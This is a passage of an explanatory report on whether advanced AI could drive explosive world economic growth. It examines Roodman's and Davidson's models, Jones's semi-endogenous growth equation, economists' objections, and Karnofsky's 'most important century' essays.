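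Davidson agreed that the ancient figures were too uncertain to decide between steady acceleration and a step, and he admitted he had not had much time to weigh the two. His case for explosive growth depended on those figures less than Roodman's curve did. He noted that growth had risen significantly even over the past 300 years. He also drew on economic models designed for the recent period of steady growth, which typically predict explosive growth if machines can replace workers almost completely. Better estimates of the population in the year 1 would not change that prediction, but they would help show whether the feedback between people and ideas has driven growth before.

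## Why has growth failed to accelerate since the 1960s?

On Roodman's curve, growth speeds up as the world economy gets larger. World output was almost nine times as large in 2019 as in 1960, but it was growing more slowly. This is probably mostly because people stopped having more children as they grew richer, and because new ideas took more and more research to find. If so, growth will keep slowing unless something replaces the role of a growing population. Roodman also allowed that the slowdown could be a long pause.

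### Three trends with different dates

World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half, as Roodman noted in his blog post. Output per person at the frontier stopped accelerating much earlier, around 1900. Davidson estimates that it has grown about 2% a year since then and sees, if anything, a slight slowdown in recent data. GWP growth, which also includes population growth and catch-up growth, kept rising until the 1960s.

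The table splits GWP growth into its two parts. The rates are calculated from the yearly figures in Roodman's paper, which does not give them in this form. The last column shows how fast GWP would have grown if it had followed his preferred curve, without the random term, from its actual level at the start of each period.

| Period | Population | GWP per person | GWP | GWP on Roodman's curve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
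| 1950–60 | 1.9% | 2.8% | 4.7% | 1.6% |
| 1960–70 | 2.0% | 3.0% | 5.0% | 2.1% |
| 1970–80 | 1.9% | 1.9% | 3.8% | 2.8% |
| 1980–90 | 1.7% | 1.3% | 3.1% | 3.5% |
| 1990–2000 | 1.4% | 1.6% | 3.1% | 4.2% |
| 2000–10 | 1.2% | 2.6% | 3.9% | 5.1% |
| 2010–19 | 1.2% | 2.4% | 3.6% | 6.4% |

The curve gives far too little growth for the postwar boom and far too much for recent decades, crossing the actual growth rate in the 1980s. This fits Roodman's remark that growth since 1990 has been slower and steadier than his model predicts.

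GWP growth fell by about 1.4 percentage points between the 1960s and the 2010s. Slower population growth accounts for about 0.8 points of that and slower growth in income per person for about 0.6. Income growth slowed partly because catch-up growth ran out. Income per person in France grew by 4.4% a year in the 1960s, when the country was still well behind the United States, and by 0.8% a year in the 2010s. Japan followed a similar pattern.

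### The broken link between output and people

In April 2019, more than a year before Roodman published his model, Scott Alexander wrote about the slowdown in a blog essay called *1960: The Year The Singularity Was Cancelled*. He credited most of the essay's good ideas to a conversation with Christiano. Alexander argued that von Foerster's forecast failed because the feedback loop between people, inventions and output broke around 1960, when families became smaller as countries became richer. He thought AI that could do research might restore the loop, since money could then buy researchers directly.

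Davidson later made much the same argument in terms of growth models. He called a population "output-bottlenecked" if producing more food and housing would make it larger. Roodman's model with several inputs assumes this, and his single equation for GWP comes from the same reasoning. But the assumption has not held in rich countries since about 1880, when births began to fall even as income per person rose.

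Alexander and Davidson date the break about eighty years apart, and how well the explanation fits depends on which date is used. Alexander's date fits total world output and population, while Davidson's fits the frontier, where growth levelled off around 1900, about twenty years after births began to fall. Frontier growth depends on new ideas, so it is the better test of a theory about ideas, and the timing there is roughly right. But it is a single case, and economists already knew the outcome when they built models to explain it.

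US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while output per person grew at a fairly constant rate. If population growth drives the growth of ideas, this fourfold fall should have slowed growth in output per person. To explain why it didn't, we need to count researchers separately from everyone else.

### Why steady growth needs ever more researchers

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a 2020 paper by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors, studied how much research it takes to keep technology advancing. In its best-known example, doubling the density of computer chips every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Chips kept improving at a steady rate only because the industry kept hiring more researchers.

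Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, had earlier built this idea into what economists call a semi-endogenous growth model. Its central equation is

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^φ

A is the level of technology and L is the number of researchers. The constant δ measures how productive research is, and is unrelated to the δ in Roodman's stochastic equation. The exponent λ is 1 if twice as many researchers make twice as much progress in a year, and lower if some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ gives the effect of existing technology on new discoveries. It is positive if past discoveries help researchers make new ones, and negative if the easy discoveries have already been made and each new one takes more work.

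Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology:

g = δ·L^λ·A^(φ−1)

If φ were exactly 1, A would drop out and growth would depend only on the number of researchers, so more researchers would mean permanently faster growth. World population is about six times what it was in 1870, and the number of researchers has also risen a great deal, but frontier growth has not risen with them. This is often raised as an objection to the idea that people produce growth. Davidson answered that the evidence only rules out values of φ near 1. When φ is lower, the rising level of technology pulls the growth rate down, and it takes more researchers to keep the rate steady.

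For g to stay constant, L^λ must grow as fast as A^(1−φ). If the number of researchers grows at the rate n, this means λ·n = (1−φ)·g, or

g = λ·n / (1−φ)

Steady growth in technology requires the number of researchers to grow at a steady percentage rate, n. If n is zero, the long-run growth rate is also zero.

Roodman's estimates give a rough size for φ. In his model, research uses up output, which already contains A, so his φ is 1 lower than the φ in this equation. His estimate of about −3 for the United States between 1930 and 2015 therefore becomes about −2. With λ at 1, technology then grows a third as fast as the number of researchers, so if researchers increase by 4% a year, technology improves by about 1.3% a year. Output per person grows about 1.5 times as fast as technology, or the familiar 2% a year, because a more productive economy also builds more machines per worker.

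Suppose the number of researchers then stops growing. The growth rate after t years is

g₀ / (1 + (1−φ)·g₀·t)

where g₀ is the growth rate at the start. With the same numbers, growth in output per person falls from 2% to about 1% after 25 years and about 0.5% after 75. Each halving takes twice as long as the one before. After a century people are about 2.2 times as rich as at the start, compared with about seven times if growth had stayed at 2%. With L fixed, Jones's equation is in fact the hyperbolic equation with a negative scale effect, B = φ − 1, so the shrinking doubling times of Roodman's curve become lengthening halving times.

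Jones's equation also explains the American record. Davidson notes that over the last 80 years the number of researchers has grown exponentially while GDP per person has grown at a constant rate. Researchers could increase faster than the population because a rising share of workers went into research and people stayed longer in education. But that share can't rise forever, so in the long run the number of researchers can grow only as fast as the population. Even in the United Nations' high projection, world population growth falls to 0.7% a year by 2100. That would support growth in output per person of about a third of a percent a year if φ is −2, or about 1% if φ is 0. The size of the slowdown depends heavily on φ, which is poorly known, but any value below 1 implies a slowdown when the number of researchers grows more slowly.

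The increasing difficulty of finding new ideas probably would not have been enough to stop the earlier acceleration in growth. In Kremer's Malthusian economy, with α at 2/3, population is proportional to A³. If a fixed share of people do research and λ is 1, then dA/dt = constant × A^(3+φ), and growth accelerates whenever φ is above −2. The American estimate of φ is right at that limit, so it is unclear whether growth would accelerate. Roodman's example also lets machines and skills grow with output, which lowers the limit to about −8. The American estimate is far above that, so growth would still accelerate.

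Davidson initially had more faith in Roodman's model. Most of the standard forecasts he looked at assume that technology improves at a constant rate, while Roodman's model is meant to explain where technology comes from, which seemed a good reason to trust it over the long run. He changed his mind because semi-endogenous models also explain this and fit growth since 1900 better. Jones had fitted one to data going back to 25,000 BCE, so such models can account for the earlier acceleration too. Davidson came to trust them by default, and would return to Roodman's model only if output began to determine population again.

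### A mismeasured boom or a long pause

Growth may have accelerated without the statistics showing it. Statisticians calculate real growth by comparing prices over time, which is hard to do for new products. Nobody could buy an iPhone in 2000 at any price, so the statistics might understate how much its arrival added. Davidson hadn't studied this closely, but he doubted that it could reconcile Roodman's model with the recent data. The new goods of the 1700s and 1800s pose the same problem, so a correction might raise old growth as much as recent growth. And when economists ask people what free services such as email are worth to them, the answers are too low to change GDP growth much.

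A rough calculation supports him. DeLong's extra factor of four for better and more varied goods, spread evenly from 1800 to 2000, adds about 0.7 percentage points to annual growth. In 2019, actual growth was about 3.6 points below Roodman's curve.

Roodman was more interested in whether the slowdown might be temporary. He pointed out that earlier slowdowns had ended in bursts of innovation such as the European Enlightenment, and that nobody can be sure this time is different. In the technical paper he added that economists can easily explain accelerating growth but have no equally simple theory of constant growth. So he could not rule out that the past two centuries of steady growth at the frontier are a "century-scale deviation" from the old acceleration. He also allowed that they might be a transition to slower growth, as Jones's equation predicts.

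The earlier slowdowns in Roodman's data look different from the present one. World output was $88 billion in both the year 200 and the year 500, and it fell from $198 billion in 1200 to $190 billion in 1400. Because output did not rise in either period, Roodman's equation gives no reason to expect faster growth. Since 1960, output has risen about tenfold. With B at 0.55, the growth rate should double each time output rises by a factor of 3.5, so it should have more than tripled. Instead it has fallen by about a third. A plague or a collapsing empire can explain a few centuries without growth, but a tenfold expansion without any acceleration suggests that the relationship between output and growth has changed.

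If growth stopped accelerating because richer people no longer have more children, acceleration could return if higher output again led to more minds producing ideas. Davidson's examples of how this could happen were a return to Malthusian conditions, human cloning and AI that can do the work of people. None of these can be inferred from the growth data, and past recoveries alone give no reason to expect one of them soon.

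### Starting the curve from actual growth

Davidson's sharpest criticism of Roodman's forecast was about its first year. Fitted to data through 2019, the model gave a median prediction of 7% growth in 2020. It predicts growth from the size of the economy, without separately accounting for recent growth rates. Output in 2020 was far larger than its twentieth-century average, so predicted growth was far higher too.

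This matters more than an error of a few points in one year. Frontier economies had recently been growing by about 2% a year. Going from 2% to 7% takes about 1.8 doublings of the growth rate, and going from 7% to 24%, which is in the range of Cotra's transformative AI, takes another 1.8. By starting at 7%, the forecast skips about half the doublings between present growth and that range. It also skips the slower half, because on a hyperbolic curve each doubling of the growth rate takes less time than the last.

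To correct this, Davidson built a variant he called the "growth multiplier" model. It scales Roodman's predicted growth by a factor that reflects how far recent growth has fallen short of the prediction. If the curve gives 7% and the economy grows by 3.5%, the factor starts at a half. How long a past shortfall keeps affecting later growth depends on a timescale he had to choose arbitrarily. In his main report he put the resulting delay to explosive growth at about 40 years. Other runs show how much depends on the starting rate:

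| Growth in 2020 | Median year in which growth reaches 30% |
| --- | --- |
| 7% (Roodman's model unadjusted) | 2043 |
| 3.5% (roughly the average for GWP over the previous 20 years) | about 2075 |
| 2% (roughly the frontier rate) | 2110 to 2140 |

The range in the last row comes partly from the arbitrary timescale and partly from a second, cruder method, which multiplies growth at every moment by 2/7. The second method is easy to check by hand. At 2/7 of the growth rate, everything takes 3.5 times as long, so the 28 years from 2019 to the explosion become 98, and the explosion moves to 2117. With B at 0.55, growth passes 30% in 2111, about six years before the explosion. Davidson's simulations gave a median of 2110.

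The lowest starting rate is probably too pessimistic for a forecast of total world output, because it measures growth in income per person in rich countries. World output also grows through population and catch-up by poorer countries. Davidson warned that his adjustments could overcorrect if recent growth had been unusually slow. He still gave the adjusted versions more weight than the original, especially for the next few decades.

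On Davidson's account, growth accelerated because rising output increased population, and the curve measures how strong that effect was in the past. Because the curve assumes this loop is still running, even a perfectly adjusted version can't forecast when something such as AI will restart it. He added that anyone who had used the model in earlier decades to predict when growth would reach 30% would have had to keep postponing the date.

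### The forecast against events

The years since 2019 allow a small test of Roodman's curve on data he did not have. Roodman used growth rates from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) to extend his series after 2010, and the same method can extend it past 2019. The rates for 2020 to 2024 come from the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2025). The rate for 2025 and the forecast for 2026 are IMF figures from October 2026, as reported in Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026). The comparison is calculated from these figures and does not appear in any of the sources. Output is in trillions of 1990 dollars.

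| Year | Actual growth | Actual GWP | GWP on Roodman's curve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 2.9% | 73.6 | 73.6 |
| 2020 | −2.7% | 71.7 | 78.7 |
| 2021 | 6.6% | 76.4 | 84.2 |
| 2022 | 3.8% | 79.3 | 90.4 |
| 2023 | 3.5% | 82.1 | 97.4 |
| 2024 | 3.3% | 84.8 | 105 |
| 2025 | 3.5% | 87.7 | 114 |
| 2026 | 3.1% (forecast) | 90.4 | 124 |

By 2025 output was about 23% below the forecast curve, at a level the curve had reached in 2021. Output had grown by about 3.0% a year since 2019, compared with 7.5% on the curve. The pandemic explains little of the gap. If output had grown by 3.5% in both 2020 and 2021, it would have reached about $91 trillion in 2025, still a fifth below the curve.

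The AI boom has not restarted the acceleration either. According to Khaleej Times, the IMF raised its 2026 growth forecast by 0.1 percentage points between July and October, largely because of investment in AI infrastructure. That investment was offsetting an energy shock from war in the Middle East. The IMF forecast US growth of 2.3% in both 2026 and 2027, and noted that imported equipment offsets some of the boost from AI investment.

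Six slow years do not refute Roodman's model by his own statistical standard, because its random term is so large for a modern economy that the shortfall is only about one standard deviation. But actual world growth has been much steadier than the model implies. Since 1950 its year-to-year standard deviation has been about 1.4 percentage points, which comes to less than 0.6 points for a six-year average. The shortfall of 4.5 points a year is more than seven times that, which is hard to attribute to bad luck.

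The predicted explosion date has kept moving later, as Davidson said it would. The median was 2031 with data up to 2000 and 2047 with data up to 2019. Restarting the preferred curve from the output forecast for 2026, with B unchanged, gives about 2051. Both the 2047 and 2051 dates depend on growth first jumping back up to the curve. If growth instead starts from 3.1%, the explosion comes around 2084.

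## How likely is explosive growth, and what did economists object?

Davidson put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at more than 10% in the conclusion of his report and at about 30% in an appendix. The experts in the best survey he could find gave it almost no probability, and the reviewer who argued with him at greatest length thought it very unlikely. They disagreed more about what very capable AI would do to an economy than about whether such AI would arrive.

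### How Davidson reached 10% and 30%

Davidson's 10% is a minimum for the chance of explosive growth. He put the chance that sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time at more than 30%, and the chance that it would then cause explosive growth at more than a third, so the combined chance is more than 10%. His best guess for the chance of explosive growth was 30%. He warned that on another day he might have said 15% or 60%, but he was confident that it was above 10%, which is the figure his conclusion uses.

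To get the best guess, he first asked when someone would build a "virtual worker", an AI that could do any task a top remote worker can. He believed such an AI would probably lead quickly to the robots that explosive growth would also need. He set a deadline of 2080, because in the models he studied, growth could take a few decades to reach 30% after machines could replace people. He then took a weighted average of three estimates.

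| Evidence | Chance of a virtual worker by 2080 | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cotra's framework, with his own adjustments | 50% | 0.7 |
| Surveys of AI researchers | 45% | 0.15 |
| His own earlier study of past technologies | 15% | 0.15 |

The average is 44%, which he treated as about 45%. Cotra's own best guess for 2080 was 70%.

He next asked whether a virtual worker would tend to produce explosive growth. He gave 80% weight to theories in which new ideas drive growth, and with realistic numbers those theories predict an explosion once machines can replace workers. He raised this to 90% because some rival theories also predict one, then cut it back to 80% because the models might fail in an economy unlike any before. He also allowed a 25% chance that an unforeseen bottleneck would prevent it, which leaves 0.8 × 0.75, or 60%. Multiplying by 45% gives 27%, and a small chance of explosive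 growth without such AI, for example from copying human minds onto computers, raises the total to about 28%.

In the same appendix, Davidson gives a probability of about 40% to income per person growing by less than 1.5% a year and about 25% to growth staying within its recent range. He gives another 8% to a long period of growth above 5% that never reaches 30%. He therefore thought a slowdown more likely than an explosion. The appendix also defines explosive growth more strictly, as output per person growing by more than 30% a year for more than ten years, yet his probability for it is the higher of the two he gives.

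His 30% relies heavily on Cotra's framework, which supplies 35 of the 44 points for AI by 2080, so it is not an independent check on her forecast. The same method gives about 11% if the timing comes only from his own earlier study, and about 43% if it comes only from her best guess. Growth economics can inform only the 60% in his estimate. He said he would have picked something more like 75% for that part if he had not broken it into steps.

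### The experts who expected 2%

The survey appeared in *Uncertainty in forecasts of long-run economic growth* (Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus, 2018). They compared experts' forecasts of income per person up to 2100 with a statistical method, and both showed much more uncertainty than studies of climate change usually assume. The experts' forecasts still implied little chance of explosive growth. Their combined forecast had a mean of 2.1% a year and a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points, and no expert's 90th percentile was above 6%. An expert could have believed in a 9% chance of explosive growth without the answers showing it, but Davidson thought this unlikely because the answers fitted a bell curve that puts the chance far below 1%.

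He discounted the survey for three reasons:

- The experts were not specialists in forecasts this long. They rated their own expertise at about 6 out of 10, where 5 meant someone who had studied the subject without specialising in it.
- The survey gave them growth rates for 1900 to 2000 and a warm-up question about recent US growth, but nothing about the longer acceleration or about AI.
- It never asked about explosive growth, or about any outcome they thought less than 10% likely.

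The survey also asked for average growth, which can obscure explosive growth late in the century. If income per person grew by 2% a year until 2090 and by 30% a year for the next ten years, the average to 2100 would be only about 5%. In the experts' combined forecast, the chance of an average that high is still well under 1%.

Davidson called the survey the most compelling evidence for steady growth, but noted that nobody knew how the experts had reached their answers. If they simply extended the trend since 1900, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the trend. His most important caveat is probably that the survey did not ask about AI, since his own argument for explosive growth depends almost entirely on AI.

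### Too far outside experience?

China's economy grew by an average of 9.5% a year between 1979 and 2018 through catch-up growth, and no large economy has sustained growth close to 30%. Davidson replied that people who ruled out unprecedented growth rates in 1750 would have been wrong, because by his figures growth had never exceeded 0.3% and they would have ruled out 3%.

Benjamin Jones, a Northwestern University economist (not the Charles Jones of the semi-endogenous model), reviewed the report for Open Philanthropy. In *Comments on "Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?"*, he objected to using the ratio of past growth rates to judge how much growth could rise again. If ancient growth was 0.3%, it has since risen tenfold to 3%, and another tenfold rise would give 30%. But if ancient growth was 0.03%, the rise was a hundredfold, and the same argument would make 300% plausible.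 If it was zero, the argument would allow any growth rate. Jones thought the data reliably show only that growth rose by about 3 percentage points.

Davidson accepted that the ratio was sensitive and relied on it less afterwards. He still thought it had some force, because an economist in 1600 who measured changes in growth in percentage points would have wrongly dismissed 3% growth. He also proposed counting only growth rates that lasted through several doublings of output, which would rule out arbitrarily low ancient rates.

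Davidson's example of an imaginary economist is weaker evidence than it seems, because he set it not long before growth took off. Sceptics who predicted in each century from 5000 BCE to 1500 that growth would not soon rise tenfold would nearly always have been right. The example shows that a growth rate can be possible even if no one has seen it, but it gives no reason to expect such a rate by 2100.

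Jones also wrote that 25 years of 30% annual growth would make people about 1,000 times as rich, or about 700 times without his rounding. By comparison, average income in the United States today is about 100 times what a person needs to survive. Davidson answered that much of the progress before modern times went into feeding more people rather than raising incomes, so incomes understate that progress. He preferred to say that ten years at 30% would bring as much progress as the last hundred years did at 3%.

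Jones granted the point about population but replied that everything depends on how long the growth lasts. A century at 30% would multiply income by 250 billion, which he considered practically the same as infinity. He found a limited period, such as a decade, more plausible. This brings his view closer to Davidson's, whose appendix requires little more than a decade. But Jones declined to give probabilities, and he never withdrew his judgement that 30% was very unlikely.

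### The missing early signs

An economy about to grow by 30% a year should already have a large sector that is growing very fast. In the industrial revolution, manufacturing grew much faster than the rest of the economy before it noticeably affected total output. The economist William Nordhaus, who co-wrote the 2018 survey, looked for comparable signs in US data. He assumed that rapid progress in information technology would drive the explosion, and worked out seven tests of how measures such as productivity, wages, the price of capital and capital owners' share of income should then change. For example, capital owners' share should rise as machines replace workers.

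Five of Nordhaus's seven tests gave no sign that explosive growth was approaching. The other two showed trends towards it, but these were so slow that a simple extrapolation puts explosive growth around 2100. Nordhaus also ran three of the tests on information technology alone. One put explosive growth more than a century away, one pointed towards it without giving a date, and one pointed against it.

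Davidson accepted that this made explosive growth before 2040 less likely, but he barely changed his view of the second half of the century. The data ended around 2014 and covered all information technology, of which machine learning was a small part. He cited a forecast that the deep learning market would grow by 42% a year between 2017 and 2023, but conceded that many small sectors grow quickly for a while without ever affecting the total.

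Jones's review explains why rapid productivity growth in one sector may not speed up growth in the whole economy. In 2018 a farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with one machine. Farming has become so productive that food is cheap, and farming's share of US output has fallen from about half to a couple of per cent. Likewise, the number of calculations a dollar buys has risen by more than 30% a year for decades, but US productivity growth has, if anything, slowed.

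Growth of 30% in one sector is therefore a useful sign only if people keep spending a large share of their income on that sector. Nordhaus's tests look at shares as well as quantities, so they are better suited to checking this than a growth rate for machine learning. But they predate the recent growth in AI companies' revenue.

### Rules, materials, experiments and people

Davidson admitted that he had spent very little time on practical obstacles. His main text gives a chance of less than 50% that some bottleneck would prevent 30% growth, and his appendix uses 25%. Using 50% instead would lower his overall estimate from 28% to about 19%.

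He offered several reasons for optimism. The rewards for removing obstacles would be huge, AI workers could run much faster than people, some businesses already grow by 30% a year under human management, and bacteria in ideal conditions can double every ten minutes. Businesses and bacteria are poor guides to a whole economy because their growth depends on outside inputs. A growing business hires workers and buys supplies from the rest of the economy, and bacteria grow that fast only while they are supplied with food, but the world economy has no outside supplier.

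In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023, revised 2024), Erdil and Besiroglu tried to quantify the obstacles to such growth. Both worked at the research group Epoch AI, and Open Philanthropy supported the project.

**Regulation.** They thought AI would be harder to hold back than nuclear power because it could bring far more money and possibly military superiority. Governments could restrict the largest training runs for a while, but better software and cheaper chips would keep lowering the cost of evading the rules. As a precedent, they cited England's attempt to stop its industrial machinery and skilled workers from leaving the country. Smugglers got around the restrictions, and England gave up in the 1840s.

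That precedent concerns one country keeping a technology from others, but Jones was more worried about people blocking AI in their own country. Doctors, lawyers and unionised government workers would fight to keep their jobs, and the owners of equipment that AI made worthless would resist it too. Davidson replied that one permissive region would be enough for explosive growth, because it would outgrow the others or persuade them to copy it.

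If a region with 5% of world output grew by 30% a year while the rest grew by 3%, world growth would start at about 4% and take about 19 years to reach 25%. Regulation is therefore more likely to delay explosive growth than to prevent it permanently, but a long delay could push it past 2100.

**Land and energy.** Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that people could use about a thousand times as much energy as they do now before matching the total that arrives from the sun, and could build on nearly a hundred times as much land. At 30% annual growth, output rises a hundredfold in about 18 years, so these limits leave room for a short period of explosive growth even without more efficient use of either.

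They also calculated how cheap an AI worker would have to be. In a simple economy with no technical progress, they found that growth passes 30% a year if one AI worker costs less than

$150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is the share of output that people save and invest. Carlsmith's best guess for the human brain is 10^15 operations a second, which cost about $15,000 at the hardware prices they used. The condition then holds if people save at least 20%, as Western countries have done in the past. If the brain needs ten times as much computing, the cost rises to $150,000 and the condition holds only if people save everything they produce.

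The calculation leaves out the price of robots and any rise in the price of chips as demand grows. They also estimated that all the world's computing hardware at the time could run at most about 100 million simulated workers, fewer than the US labour force. Explosive growth would need far more chip factories as well as better AI.

**Time and physical experience.** Jones doubted that the world could rebuild itself every few years. The move from horses to aircraft required airports, suppliers and trained crews, and 30% growth would require larger changes much more often. Automation does not speed up every task. Self-driving cars replace drivers, but a million more of them would not get anyone across town faster. An AI that needed a larger particle collider to test its theory would have to wait for someone to build it.

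One of Davidson's two suggestions for growing without much new infrastructure was to raise everyone to the living standard of people who consume $1 million a year. World income per person was about $10,000, so this would be a hundredfold increase, enough for 18 years of growth at 30%. Jones replied that this was a different argument, about poor countries catching up. He said most of them lag because of corruption, conflict and weak property rights, and he saw no account of how AI would fix those problems. Davidson answered that a shortage of skills explains part of the gap, since skilled workers who move to poor countries still earn high salaries there.

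Infrastructure remains a problem, though. People who spend $1 million a year own large houses, travel a great deal, and pay for many hours of other people's work. Providing all that for eight billion people would take an enormous amount of building.

His other suggestion was expert services, such as medicine, law, teaching and software, which AI could supply in any quantity over existing networks. AI could also coach plumbers and factory workers as they worked. Jones calculated that if AI became infinitely productive at half of all tasks, income per person would rise by only 50%, because the other half would limit output. Davidson assumed that people could substitute more easily between tasks and calculated a fourfold rise instead.

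Growth of 30% a year would produce a 50% gain in about a year and a half and a fourfold gain in about five years, but Davidson's appendix requires such growth to last more than ten. His case therefore depends on AI moving on to new kinds of work, and he suggested building with robots and extending human life. Erdil and Besiroglu add that people might not trust AI to act without supervision. If a quarter of tasks stayed with humans for that reason and the tasks depended strongly on each other, output would rise only about eightfold.

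The answers to these obstacles are weakest for slow experiments and slow construction. More intelligence can reduce the number of experiments needed, but none of the three authors estimated by how much.

### Growth in what?

Anton Korinek, another economist who reviewed a draft, questioned the choice of measure. In *Comments on GWP Growth*, he pointed out that statisticians designed GDP to value what humans consume and the investment that serves it. An AI system's electricity and maintenance count as intermediate goods, which GDP leaves out. If AI systems also drove up the price of energy, human GDP could even fall.

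Korinek compared an AI takeoff to two islands that trade. Humans live on one and sell oil to the AIs on the other, whose technology becomes twice as good every year. The humans get marvellous services, but these are a small part of what they buy, and the oil they burn themselves gets more expensive. Human GDP rises slowly while the AI island's nearly doubles every year. One of Korinek's central scenarios was an AI takeoff in which human GDP stagnates.

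This objection applies as much to Cotra's definition as to Davidson's forecast. In Korinek's islands scenario, AI would overturn the global balance of power without raising measured growth to 20–30%, so a low probability of explosive growth would be weak evidence against the arrival of powerful AI. Davidson came to think that he should separate human output from AI output, and that AI output could probably grow by 30% a year for longer.

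Korinek also distrusted extrapolation in general. He gave the example of the largest organisms on Earth, which stayed microscopic for billions of years and then grew quickly up to the dinosaurs. Extending that curve would have predicted animals tall enough to touch the moon. He thought several unrelated processes might have produced the record of economic growth by chance, and he wanted to give significant weight to the possibility that no past pattern would continue. Davidson agreed and revised the report to say that all the models might omit something important.

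They differed over steady growth, which Davidson argued theory gives little reason to expect. In many models, growth stays exponential only if one parameter has exactly the right value, and otherwise speeds up or fades. Jakub Growiec, who also reviewed a draft, had proved this for a wide class of models in 2007. Davidson took this as a reason to widen the range of possible futures to include both faster and slower growth. He cited *Fully Grown*, by Dietrich Vollrath, another of his reviewers, among the arguments for slower growth.

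Korinek answered that every useful theory, including Newton's physics, imposes exact conditions on the world, and that what matters is whether those conditions are plausible and fit the evidence. His point weakens the argument that steady growth is unlikely to last because models need exact conditions to produce it. It does not affect Davidson's better reason for expecting a slowdown, that the number of researchers will probably grow more slowly as population growth falls.

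Korinek agreed that faster-than-exponential growth deserved to be taken seriously over periods that matter to people. But he saw no clear sign in the data that machines were gradually becoming better substitutes for workers, which a forecast based on growth data alone would require.

### Estimates since 2021

Erdil and Besiroglu examined nine objections and judged five unlikely to block explosive growth and four very unlikely to. Small risks can still add up. If five obstacles each had a 15% chance of blocking growth and were independent, the chance that none of them did would be 44%. Erdil and Besiroglu argued, however, that the obstacles are not independent, since AI able to overcome one would probably be good at overcoming others. They concluded that, given AI that can do nearly all human work, explosive growth this century was about as likely as not, and that any estimate under 20% was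 unreasonably low.

They mistakenly described Davidson's 30% as also conditional on such AI. That figure already includes the chance that the AI never comes, so the one to compare with theirs is his 60%. Their estimate is therefore slightly lower than his, even though they count a single year of 30% growth as explosive and he required more than ten years. They also wrote that the odds of widespread automation and an explosion both happening this century were about even. This is exactly consistent with their estimate only if the AI is almost certain to arrive, so it is safest to read "about even" loosely.

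Others were less convinced. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) called both reports useful thought experiments with limited methods. Even economists who were hopeful about AI did not necessarily expect 30% growth. Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth* quotes Erik Brynjolfsson as "very bullish" about the chances of faster productivity growth, but that could mean much less than a tenfold increase.

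Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate is at the low end. He multiplied the share of work that AI could profitably take over within ten years, which he put at under 5%, by the average cost saving, and got a total productivity gain of about 0.7% over the decade. He was estimating the effect of AI much like the systems of the time on a small part of the economy, while Davidson asked about AI that could replace any remote worker. Both could be right, and Acemoglu's figure is weak evidence about the effects of AI that capable.

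*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a newer survey, bears more directly on the dispute because it asked experts to suppose that AI advances quickly. In its "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks, and the experts expected US growth of around 4% a year by 2050. Government agencies and private forecasters typically expect 2.0% in the medium run and 1.7% in the long run. The experts also expected the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62% to 55%, and attributed about half of the drop, or around 10 million jobs, to AI.

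This partly answers Davidson's complaint that the 2018 survey had never mentioned AI. When the question includes AI, the experts expect growth to double to 4%, which is still far below 30%. But in the scenario AI surpasses people at many tasks, not all, and the experts evidently assumed that most adults who work now would still have jobs. Davidson's models predict explosive growth only when machines do nearly all the work. The experts disagreed with one another mainly about the economic effects of highly capable AI, as Jones and Davidson had in 2021.

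## What did the "most important century" essays build on the growth models?

Karnofsky wrote on Cold Takes that the main point of his 2021 essays was that the distant future could arrive much sooner than people imagine, because the right kind of AI could cause explosive progress. That idea comes from the growth models, but his estimates of when such AI might be developed came mostly from other sources.

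Karnofsky (2021) published his plan for the series, *"Most important century" series*, on June 30, five days after Davidson's full report. It introduced eleven posts. In *The "most important century" blog post series*, which summarizes the series, he claimed little originality. He credited much of his thinking to Christiano, the researcher Carl Shulman and Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, and to the reports by Cotra, Davidson, Roodman and their colleagues.

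Karnofsky's phrase "most important century" referred to two possibilities. Humans as we know them might stop being the main force in world events soon after transformative AI arrives. Whatever replaced them might then be able to build a stable civilisation that filled the galaxy and lasted for billions of years. His opening essay argues that even if such a civilisation is 100,000 years away, people alive now are in an unusual position because they are among the first people who will ever live. The later essays try to show that the change could happen this century.

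### A machine that copies people

In *The Duplicator*, Karnofsky borrowed a machine from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes*. A person walks in, and two identical people walk out. Each one costs something to make, but there is no limit on the number of copies.

He used the machine to explain the loop between people, ideas and output. Two people live on 2 units of food, and each has an idea that doubles the harvest. Food rises to 8 units, which feeds 8 people. Each of them has a weaker idea, which raises the harvest by only half, but together the eight ideas raise it to 205 units. Growth speeds up even though ideas have become harder to find. The loop broke when people stopped having more children as they grew richer, and the machine would restore it.

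A footnote gives starting numbers for a small economy with such a machine. A hundred people produce 100 units a year, every 10 units are enough to make one more copy, and a hundred people have enough ideas to raise productivity by 5% a year. The table applies those rules over time, assuming that ideas rise in proportion to the number of people. The last column keeps the population at 100.

| Year | Output with copying | Output without copying |
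| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 189 | 122 |
| 10 | 607 | 155 |
| 15 | about 6,400 | 198 |
| 19 | about 12 million | 241 |

The example overstates growth in both columns. It has no land or machines, so adding copies never reduces what each one can produce. Its ideas also never get harder to find, whereas in Jones's equation a fixed number of researchers produces slower and slower growth. Karnofsky also wrote that growth had been constant over the last few hundred years, though the growth rate of world output had kept rising until the 1960s.

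In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, Karnofsky moved from the comic strip to simulations of people that run on computers, a technology he thought almost certainly possible. Besides multiplying, digital people might run thousands or millions of times faster than humans, or make hundreds of temporary copies of themselves to try different solutions to a problem and keep the one that succeeded. They would lack bodies, but he thought this mattered little for growth as long as they could do whatever it takes to build more computers.

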